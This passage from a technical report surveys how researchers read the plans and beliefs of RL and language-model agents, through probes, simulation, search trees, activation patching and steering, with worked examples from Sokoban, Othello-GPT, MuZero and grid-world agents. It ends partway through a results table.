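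An observer can also simulate the agent instead of reading its internals. Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside DRC and IMPALA, ran each agent inside it for five steps, and gave the resulting rollout to the predictor. This is like branching a run, but in a learned copy of the environment. Simulation worked even better than reading MuZero's or Thinker's plans, because the learned copy was almost perfect.

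The researchers then made the models worse by either shrinking the network, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displaying the agent up to one square from its true position. The small model predicted that a box would pass through a wall. In the other two cases, the agent faded or vanished from the predicted images. Action prediction generally suffered less when it relied on the explicit planners' plans than on simulations of DRC or IMPALA. A planner can often find a good move with a rough model, but an agent in a faulty simulation sees boards unlike any it met in training and may behave strangely. For predictions about the blue square, neither method was consistently better.

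All of these results come from one puzzle game, and the tests with poor models used only one trained agent of each kind. The agents always took their most probable action, which makes them easier to predict than agents that choose at random among several actions.

### Why a readable plan can mislead

MuZero carries out only the first move of its plan, then searches again from a new observation and may choose a different path. The predictor in Chung and colleagues' study already knew the first move, so all five actions it had to predict came from the part of the plan that MuZero could still change. The 87% suggests that MuZero seldom changed it, but moves in Sokoban have predictable results. Plans would probably change more often in a less predictable environment.

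The pictures in a plan may also be wrong. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to predict only rewards, values and its own choice of moves. The training did not require its hidden states to match the real board, and they note that the agent can in effect invent its own rules if they lead to good planning. A model that predicts the right values for every way of acting is called value-equivalent, and in principle an agent could plan perfectly with such a model even if it looked nothing like the world.

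He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether even the values MuZero predicts are accurate. They trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The agents' models predicted the reward from short sequences of actions almost exactly, but the errors grew for longer sequences. The errors were also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose, since it had little experience of them.

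He and colleagues then removed the policy prior from the search, so that it explored all moves evenly. This search worked with the true rules, but with the learned model it failed completely in the spacecraft and Breakout tasks. The prior had been keeping the search among familiar moves, where the model was more accurate. A search tree is therefore least reliable about the moves the agent rejected. An observer can use the tree to see why the agent rejected a move, but not to judge whether the move would have turned out badly.

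To see what MuZero's hidden states contain, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained it on two board games and three Atari games with an added decoder that turns those states back into boards or images. The decoder had little effect on the agents' play overall. This agrees with *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), where adding a similar training target made MuZero's model more faithful without changing what planning contributed. For positions from recent training games, the decoded boards were accurate and the Atari images roughly right. The reconstructions got worse the further ahead the model predicted, especially in Atari and for small moving objects.

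The researchers also decoded a search tree from Gomoku, a game won by the first player to line up five stones. Some branches placed a stone on an occupied point. In another branch, White completed a line of five after Black had already won. MuZero's search can reach such positions because it checks which moves are legal only at the root and does not stop when a game ends. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurry, but the values still correctly favoured Black. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. Someone who looked only at the decoded boards would have thought the agent was confused, even though the values it used to choose a move were right.

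Errors in the decoded image can also come from the decoder. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the decoder often failed to draw the ball even for the current frame. A ball covers very few pixels, so a decoder can leave it out and still get most of the image right. The agent still averaged 359 points, against 383 for one trained without a decoder, so its hidden state probably tracked the ball.

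Guei and colleagues suggest that MuZero tolerates its model's errors because the search averages many values, some too high and some too low. But this tolerance is limited, since performance fell in Breakout and Ms. Pacman with thousands of simulations per move.

In Atari games, the tree may not determine the action. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still played well there with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior. By the end of training, the prior had apparently learned most of what the search could add. In Go, however, more search kept improving play. An observer can compare the move the search chose with the one the prior favoured. If they are the same, the agent would probably have made that move without the tree.

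Dreamer-style agents have similar problems. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained five agents that learn with the help of a world model, including the third-generation Dreamer. The world models' rollouts looked consistent when each agent's own policy chose the actions. When a separately trained Pong player chose them instead, balls disappeared or reversed direction in mid-air, and paddles vanished or failed to respond.

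The researchers next trained a new policy from scratch inside each finished world model and tested it in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. The STORM agent had scored 18.7, but the policy trained inside its model scored −21. For Dreamer, the score fell from −5.5 to −20.9. Each result comes from a single training run, but four of the agents showed the same pattern in most of 26 Atari games. When an agent keeps correcting its world model with new experience, the model only has to be accurate about situations close to those the agent is meeting. So the model's rollouts are a better guide to what the agent expects on its usual course than to what would happen if it did something else.

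Lu and colleagues suspected that the models learned too little about the ball, so they added a training penalty for errors in that part of the image. Policies trained inside the improved models scored 6 to 12 points higher for four of the five agents, but still fell well short of a perfect score.

### Training an agent to act on its own reports

A decoder reports what an agent's activations contain, but the agent never receives the report. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) tried to make the report affect the agent's behaviour by feeding it back to the agent as an input. They distinguish correlational faithfulness, where the agent behaves as the report would lead one to expect, from causal faithfulness, where changing the report changes the agent's behaviour to match.

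Their agent moves around a building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains a duck with a different made-up name, and the agent has to fetch the duck it is told to. The ducks usually keep their names from one trial to the next, so remembering them helps, but the names have a 10% chance of being reshuffled. At every step the agent reports which room it believes each name belongs to. The researchers used the true locations as training targets for these reports.

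Feeding the report back to the agent had almost no effect alone. The agent's memory already contained the same information, so the agent could ignore the report. Roy and colleagues therefore sometimes reset the memory to its state at the start of the episode but kept the latest report. The agent then had to rely on the report to know where the ducks were.

They tried three training goals for the agent after a reset: to maximize reward, to reconstruct the memory it had lost, or to act as it would have acted without the reset. They tested each one by inserting a false report that the requested duck was in a randomly chosen room and recording whether the agent went there. With all three goals, the agent followed the false report far more often than an agent with an ordinary decoder. Training for reward worked best. When the reports were sentences instead of lists of rooms, the effect was weaker,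 and the memory-reconstruction goal stopped working.

In these tests the researchers also reset the agent's memory whenever they inserted a false report. The results show that the agent can act on its report when it has no memory to rely on. With its memory intact, it may still act on the memory and produce the report without using it. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the reset, and suggest going back to more recent memories in training so that the agent learns to combine its memory with the report.

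### Written beliefs that can overrule a language model

Several language model agents from 2026 keep a written record of their beliefs and revise it as they act. In some, the model reads this record before it acts, but it can still disregard what it reads. For example, one household agent went looking for a knife that its latest observation had listed.

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which ordinary program code applies the written beliefs. The agent keeps two records. One describes the current situation and starts afresh with each task. The other contains rules about how the environment works, in the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will happen". One rule is that cooling an object with a fridge works only if the agent is holding the object and standing at the open fridge.

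A rule begins as a hypothesis, usually after something unexpected happens. In most of the test environments, it can influence actions only after the agent has confirmed it in at least two tasks and with at least two objects. If later observations contradict the rule, the program narrows or withdraws it. In one series of tasks, a blue key opened a door for the first 20 episodes, and then the researchers switched to a green key without telling the agent. In the log, the blue-key rule fails in episodes 21 and 22, and a new green-key rule passes its tests in episode 26. An observer can therefore see when the belief changed and the evidence for the change.

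At each step, the language model drafts an action without seeing either record. A separate call to the model predicts what the action will do. The program then checks whether any confirmed rule applies, corrects the prediction if so, and may replace the draft. In one household task, the model drafted an action to cool a mug while the agent was across the kitchen from the fridge. The program sent the agent to the fridge first, and the agent finished the task in ten decisions. A comparison agent without the rules tried to cool the mug from where it stood and never recovered.

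The program logs both the draft and the final action, so an observer can count how often a rule changed the action. Over 134 household tasks with the model Claude Haiku 4.5, confirmed rules supported 707 actions. The program had changed the draft in 324 of these, and the model had already proposed the same action in the other 383. The agent completed 66% of the tasks, compared with 43% for the version without rules.

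In 90 simulated science tasks, by contrast, confirmed rules guided only 14 of the agent's actions, while 424 steps were experiments to test hypotheses. In the tasks with keys and doors, a version that learned and tested rules as usual but never acted on them succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 70% for the full agent. A version with no learned rules had succeeded less than 1% of the time on a similar set of tasks. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the experiments, which sometimes brought the agent most of the way to its goal.

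When the program overrides the language model's draft, the written rules govern EvoBelief's action, and the log gives the actual reason for the change. The rules reveal much less about the model, which never reads them and does not learn from the program when a draft has been replaced. When the program lets a draft stand, the reasons for that action are somewhere in the model's activations.

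## Decoding beliefs from activations and testing whether they are used

When an agent keeps no written record of its beliefs, researchers usually look for them by training probes on its activations. They can then change the activations to test whether the agent uses the information the probes decode.

### How researchers make a probe

Take the agent that is looking for a key in one of two rooms. A researcher runs it many times, saves its activations at a chosen step and layer, and labels each set with the key's true location, which the simulator supplies. A linear probe turns the activations into a probability:

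P(key on the left) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. The expression w · a multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The constant b shifts the total, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, while the agent's own weights stay fixed.

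Suppose there are only two activations, and training gives w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = 0.1. For a new state with activations (2.0, 0.6), the total is 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4, and the probe gives a probability of 0.80 that the key is on the left. For (−1.0, 0.8), the total is −1.1 and the probability is 0.25. The researcher then counts how often the probe is right on runs not used to train it.

The weights also define a direction, and adding a positive multiple of w to the activations raises the probability the probe assigns to the left room. A nonlinear probe replaces the single sum with a small network. It can find more complicated patterns, but it can also do more of the inference itself.

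Training the probe to predict the true facts pushes it towards the best estimate that the activations allow, which may not be the estimate the agent acts on.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. Researchers use four main controls.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Trains the same kind of probe on the agent's observations | The probe worked out the fact from observations that the network merely passed along |
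| Untrained network | Trains the probe on a copy of the network with random weights | The fact would survive any scrambling of the input, so training contributed nothing |
| Control task | Trains the probe on random labels | The probe is flexible enough to learn almost any labels |
| Held-out states | Tests the probe on runs or situations missing from its training data | The probe memorized its examples |

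In Sobotka and colleagues' strategy games, a probe on the raw game history decoded the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves, almost as well as a probe on the language model's activations. The raw-history probe was near chance at decoding the opponent's type, which takes more inference. The language model must therefore have done some of that inference itself.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks in a study of probes for grammar. To make one, a researcher gives every distinct word a random part of speech, so that a probe can only succeed by memorizing the assignments. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe found real structure or exploited accidental features (*Understanding AI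 from the Inside*, 2026).

The probe isn't always the cause of a poor result on a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reached about 94% accuracy on real part-of-speech labels and 74% on random ones, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison. Another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the control's assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe, not from the network's representations.

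Random labels can also be too easy to beat. An agent usually holds the key late in a run, so a probe for "has the key" might only be detecting the step number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handled a similar problem by shuffling the real labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. All 50 of its main probes still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

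### Early readings of agents' memories

OpenAI Five is a set of five recurrent networks that beat the world champions in April 2019 at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small nonlinear decoders on the networks' hidden states to predict events such as destroying a tower, reaching a part of the map or dying.

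For events like the destruction of a tower, the target was 1 just before the event and shrank by a factor of 1 − 1/900 for every step further back. The agents took about 7.5 steps a second, so the target a minute before an event was about 0.61. The researchers trained the decoder on 34-second pieces of games, and many of the events fell outside them. When that happened, they took the decoder's own prediction at the end of the piece and discounted it for each earlier step.

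In one game against the champions, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out. In another, they predicted an attack on a tower but stopped predicting it when an enemy came to defend the tower. In tests on 1,000 other games, hidden states from later in training allowed earlier predictions.

Raiman and colleagues took this as evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. But an experienced spectator can often predict an attack from the positions of the characters, and the hidden state may simply have represented those positions well. The researchers didn't train a decoder on the raw game state, which would have shown how much the hidden state added, or edit the hidden state to see whether the team would call off an attack.

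Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, built a decoder that answers English questions from an agent's hidden state. Their agents explored a room containing objects in 50 shapes and 10 colours, and earned a reward for visiting each object. At the end, the decoder received the agent's hidden state and a question such as "What shape is the red object?" Training the decoder did not alter the agent, so the decoder could use only what the agent had already stored.

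The result depended heavily on how the agent was trained. The SimCore agent was also trained to predict the images it would see next, and the decoder answered 60% of questions correctly from its state. For an ordinary recurrent agent, the decoder answered 31% correctly, barely more than the 29% it got from the questions alone. On questions about the shapes of objects, it scored 72% for SimCore and 4% for the ordinary agent. Both agents had visited all the objects, so the ordinary agent had seen the answers but hadn't kept them in a form the decoder could use.

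Deeper decoders helped with SimCore but never with the ordinary agent. Das and colleagues also removed certain combinations, such as blue tables, from the decoder's training and then tested it on questions about them. Accuracy fell somewhat but stayed well above chance, so the decoder had learned more than a list of objects. These results don't show that SimCore used the colours and shapes, and doing so would have helped little with its task.

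### Three ways to test for use

Ablation removes the decoded information from the activations. A researcher can subtract the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction, or replace the activations with their average over many runs. If the agent behaves as before, it probably didn't need that copy of the information. If it does worse, the edit may have damaged something else, so researchers compare the effect with that of removing a random direction.

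Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations:

a′ = a + αw

In the earlier example, subtracting 3.15 times w from the activations (2.0, 0.6) lowers the probe's probability for the left room from 0.80 to 0.20. Arithmetic guarantees this drop, so the test is whether the agent now goes to the right-hand room. Researchers have also used this method to change the plans of agents that play Sokoban.

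Activation patching takes its replacement values from a real run. The researcher saves activations from a donor run, starts a base run that differs in one fact, and overwrites its activations with the donor's. The recovered fraction measures how far the patch moves the output from the base towards the donor:

recovered fraction = (patched − base) / (donor − base)

Suppose the agent enters the left room with probability 0.10 in the base run, where the sensor read "right", and 0.90 in the donor run, where it read "left". If patching one layer raises the base run's probability to 0.70, the recovered fraction is (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75. The fraction is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully reproduces the donor run's probability, though values can fall outside this range. When the two runs give nearly the same output, the denominator is close to zero and the fraction means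 little.

### A board inside a network that saw only moves

The best-known use of these tests began with *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a transformer to continue lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any enemy discs caught between their own. The transformer, Othello-GPT, saw 20 million random games as lists of squares such as "E3", but never a board or the rules. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers left out of training every game that began with one of the four possible openings, the error rate rose only to 0.02%, so memorized games can't explain the result.

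They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

| | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a useful control because even a network with random weights keeps some information about the moves. A nonlinear probe did much better than a linear one on the trained network but hardly any better on the untrained one, so the probe wasn't just reconstructing the board from the moves.

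To test whether the network used the decoded board, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a different disc there. They repeated this at every layer from the middle of the network onwards, because later layers would otherwise restore the original board from unedited activations. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. The edit also worked on boards that legal play can't produce, with an average of 0.06 errors against 2.59.

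The linear probe had failed because of its labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, and a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. A black disc is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so a probe for colour has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which no single weighted sum can do. Nanda and colleagues could then flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding the probe's direction at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. A failed linear probe may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong description of the fact.

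Their results also suggest that the decoded board doesn't explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, the network often predicted the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be decoded. Because most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, the network might not need the full board to predict them. Yet editing the board representation still changed the predictions in endgames, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to have more than one way of arriving at a move.

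*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models and found that all of them learned the board layout, with very similar features. The original network predicted moves but did not play to win. It shows that training on moves can produce an internal representation of the board, and that this representation affects which moves the network predicts, but it provides little evidence about how an agent with a goal would use one.

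### When the tests mislead

An ablation or a patch can fail to change an agent's behavior even though the agent uses the information. The network may hold a second copy elsewhere, or later layers may restore what the edit removed. Another possible reason, from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, is that language models have backup components that become active only when an edit disables the usual ones.

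Their main subject is the opposite error, in which a patch works for the wrong reason. It concerns patches along a single direction. With v for a direction of length one, such a patch changes the base activations to:

a_patched = a_base + (v · a_donor − v · a_base) v

A network can copy its input x to its output by first turning x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and then adding 0 times the first, 2 times the second and 1 times the third. The first number has no effect on the output. The second would have an effect but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

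Now let the base input be 1 and the donor input 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Choose the direction that gives equal weight to the first two numbers and none to the third. The patch adds 2 to each of the first two numbers, producing (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as the donor's. The recovered fraction is therefore 1, even though the patch didn't change the third number, which normally determines the output. Instead, the patch used the difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to change the second number, which does affect the output but is normally 0.

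Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to somebody. The right completion is "Mary", and the model chooses it partly by whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched one layer for a direction that would change the answer when patched, and found one that removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name. Patching the whole layer instead strengthened that preference by 8%, so part of the layer seemed to carry information that the whole layer did not.

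They then split the direction into two parts. The part that could not reach later layers had no effect alone, as expected, but when they removed it, the direction's effect fell to 13.5%. A direction from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, kept nearly all its effect when they removed the part with no direct influence. They regard that direction as genuine.

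Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even sensible explanations count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples in real models result from how the researchers trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network partly supports this objection because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, describing the same network with rotated axes makes the suspicious direction the genuine one. They reply that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. Even if "illusion" is too strong a word, researchers can easily check a direction by comparing it with the whole layer and by removing its disconnected part.

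Another problem is that the patched state (3, 2, 1) never occurs in a normal run, where the second number is always zero. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) therefore measures how far patched activations lie from normal ones, in units similar to standard deviations, and flags any distance above 2. If a flagged patch also has a sizeable effect, the library treats that effect as suspect. But an unusual state does not always make a result worthless. For example, Othello-GPT's predictions still followed the rules on boards it could never have encountered.

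### A language model agent's map of a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these methods on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a grid to reach a goal. At every step it received the whole grid as text, wrote out its reasoning and chose a direction. The grids measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes.

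The researchers saved activations at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning began. They trained a probe to predict what a square contained from these activations and the square's coordinates. Applying the probe to every square produced a map. A nonlinear probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. In 11 × 11 grids it reached 76%, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The maps were blurred because the probe usually found the agent and the goal but also marked several neighbouring squares. Its top prediction for the position of each was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids.

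After the model had reasoned, the decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. A decoder for the model's upcoming moves predicted the next move with 41.5% accuracy before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, where guessing would give 25%. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% expected from random guesses. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the activations represent from the surroundings towards the immediate choice.

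They also worked out the best moves on each decoded map, and on average 82.5% of the agent's moves were among them. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, about 58% were correct on the decoded map, so the agent may often have acted sensibly on an inaccurate picture of the grid. But its moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map in nearly every condition, and most of the moves that were wrong on the map were correct on the real grid, so the probe must have missed information that the agent used. Moves can also easily agree with the map on an open floor, where two of the four moves are often equally good. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) extends this comparison in a similar grid with a key and a locked door.

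For the patching test, the researchers moved the agent or the goal so that the original and altered grids shared no best move. They kept only cases where the model had chosen correctly in both grids. Replacing activations at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at all layers together did change the move, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the action. In a control where the move should have stayed the same, it did in all 144 cases.

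Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over many layers. This fits the Othello result, where editing one layer was not enough either. However, replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so we learn little from its success about where the model keeps its map. Alternatively, the map at the end of the prompt may be mostly a by-product, because the grid stays in the text and the model can use it directly while it reasons. Similarly, when Sobotka and colleagues steered their models towards a particular belief, the final action changed only weakly.

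### Reading degrees of belief

All these probes were built to find a single answer, such as which disc is on a square, but activations can also represent a probability for each possibility. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on symbols from a process that moves at random between three hidden states. An ideal observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point according to the updating rule from the start of this report. For this process, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

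The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the three probabilities, and the same fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the linear map couldn't have produced the pattern from unrelated activations.

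Shai and colleagues used a second process to test whether the network kept more information than it needed to predict the next symbol. The process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, and repeats. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it does help predict the third. Two beliefs can therefore give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched differences in the next prediction (R² = 0.31). For this process, they had to combine the activations of all layers to find the full pattern.

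They did not test whether the network used these beliefs. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did so with the three-state network and found that an accurate probe can point in a useless direction. An ordinary linear fit gives each independent direction in the activations this weight:

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance of the direction + penalty)

Suppose one direction has a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, while another has a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. An ordinary fit, which has no penalty, gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the second dominates the probe. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01.

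The ordinary probe decoded the beliefs with about one fortieth of the penalized probe's squared error. But steering along the ordinary probe's direction hardly changed the network's output, and the error after steering was about 110 times as large as with the penalized probe. In the language model Llama-2-7B, steering with a penalized probe for people's birth years could shift the predicted decade, while steering with an ordinary one had no effect. Steering got worse again when the penalty was too large, so Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by how well the interventions work.

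Penalized probes can mislead in the opposite way, by missing information that is present. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) shrank one part of a belief to 3% of its size in the activations and adjusted the readout to compensate. An ordinary probe still recovered that part with an R² of 0.95, but a penalized probe's R² fell to 0.14. An ordinary probe is therefore better for testing whether information is present, and a penalized one is better for finding a direction to steer.

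In their main experiment, the researchers took small transformers that had learned to track two hidden variables, then trained them to choose actions for which only one of the variables mattered. After the transformers were trained on a demonstrator's choices, a probe recovered the part of the other variable that affects the next symbol 98% as well as before. To measure use without a probe, the researchers swapped histories that differed only in the evidence about that variable. The effect on the choice had fallen to 15% of its earlier size, so the decision had largely stopped depending on a belief that the probe could still decode.

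Later work has extended Shai and colleagues' finding. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) traces the patterns to attention, which moves information between tokens and carries out a restricted form of belief updating. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) finds belief patterns in other types of network. Some match compact mathematical models borrowed from quantum theory better than they match ordinary probabilities over hidden states, so a researcher who looks only for such probabilities may miss these patterns. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes belief patterns in general terms as vectors that determine the probability of any future sequence.

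Large language models can form such beliefs about a process that is new to them. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) decoded these beliefs with linear probes and, in two test settings, changed the model's predictions by patching them. In OLMo-2-1B, the probe was also accurate, but even replacing the full residual stream had no effect. When a patch does change the predictions, a stricter test is whether they match the correct ones, which theory gives exactly for the processes in these studies. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* warns that this comparison must use the correct probabilities for the same step as the patch, because those for the next step are different.

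Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on many related prediction and gambling tasks. The networks behaved much like ideal Bayesian agents, which update their beliefs exactly by the rules of probability. Their internal computations were also similar enough for one kind of agent to approximately simulate the other. In Lambrechts' experiments, agents whose memory carried more information about the correct belief earned more reward. Learning to predict may help memory carry this information, as it did for SimCore. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) reports that adding a prediction module brought agents' memories closer to the ideal beliefs, including in the tiger problem.

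*Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) estimated uncertainty from the memories of ordinary recurrent agents and found the estimates overconfident under several assumptions. Before relying on a decoded probability of 0.95, an observer should check that beliefs decoded with that probability are correct about 95% of the time.

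## Plans found inside networks that were given no planner

If a probe can predict an agent's actions many steps ahead, as with OpenAI Five, the agent may be following a plan, even if nobody built a planner into it. The best-studied case is the DRC agent, one of the Sokoban players in the study by Chung and colleagues. They left open whether the agent's hidden state contained a plan.

### The game and the network

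A Sokoban level here is an 8 × 8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Pushing the nearest box to the nearest target may also block the other boxes, so it helps to work out later pushes before making the first one.

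The DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) is a recurrent network that learns the game by trial and error. Its hidden state has the same layout as the board. In each of three layers, every square has 32 activations, and each update combines a square's activations with those of the squares around it. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move, which makes nine layers of computation.

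### Drawing the decoded plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. To look for such sequences in the DRC, they defined two facts about every square of the board:

- The agent's approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
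- The box's push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each fact can also take the value "never". Both facts depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could only fill them in after an episode ended.

The researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The simplest probes took as input only the 32 activations for one square. Such a probe has 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a route itself. A probe that always answered "never" would be right about most squares, so the researchers scored the probes by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares in a class and wrongly includes few others.

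The probes scored far higher on the network's activations than on the raw board. Giving a probe the eight neighbouring squares as well raised its score a lot on the raw board, but hardly at all on the activations. The network must therefore have already collected the relevant information from the surrounding squares and stored the result at each square.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and tested similar probes on levels chosen for their difficulty. The probes' F1 score was 86% for box directions and 72% for agent directions. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

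When Bush and colleagues drew an arrow on every square for which a probe predicted a direction, the arrows mostly formed connected paths leading from boxes to targets. Some paths had a gap where one arrow was missing. In pictures from successive moments, some paths grow forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several can grow at once. In one level, the arrows first follow a short route that turns out to be blocked, then switch to a longer one. In another, the agent changes its plan for which target a box will go to.

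The researchers compare this to a search that runs from both ends in parallel and rejects bad routes. But the pictures are selected examples, and they don't show why an arrow changed.

### Computing while the game stands still

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent's plan improves through computation alone. During normal play, a decoded plan may improve simply because the board changes and fewer moves remain, so they made the agent stay in place for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. This gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation on an unchanged board. After each round, they decoded the plan and compared it with what the agent later did. The decoded plan's F1 score rose over the 15 rounds. Because the network had received no new information, the improvement must have come from its own computation.

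They also examined copies of the network saved after every million steps of early training. The copies with the most accurately decodable plans tended to solve the most additional levels when given five waiting steps. This fits the idea that the agent uses the extra time to improve its plan, although the two abilities could also develop together for other reasons.

Giving Taufeeque and colleagues' agent six waiting steps raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, it otherwise moved the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Waiting seems to help mainly by preventing a hasty push that makes the rest of the level impossible.

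The agent sometimes delays a push without being made to. It walks in a loop back to where it started without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 such loops and found that most began within the first five steps of a level. At the start of a loop, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at similar times outside loops. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step inside loops and 0.60 outside them.

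This could still be a coincidence, so the researchers forced the agent to wait six steps at the start of a level. About 75% of the early loops disappeared. In another test, they stopped the agent just before it began a loop and made it stand still for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for 30 steps or more.

Finally, the researchers retrained the agent with an option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking in loops, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. A few loops may be accidents, but most therefore seem to serve as thinking time, which training rewarded because it prevented serious mistakes.

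### Editing the plan

To test whether the decoded plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a slightly longer one. The routes were for the agent itself in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then steered the agent's activations by adding the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and a movement direction to the square where the long route began. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

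For comparison, they made the same edits with directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. They tested 200 levels of each type and repeated everything with five sets of probes:

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random control | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random control |
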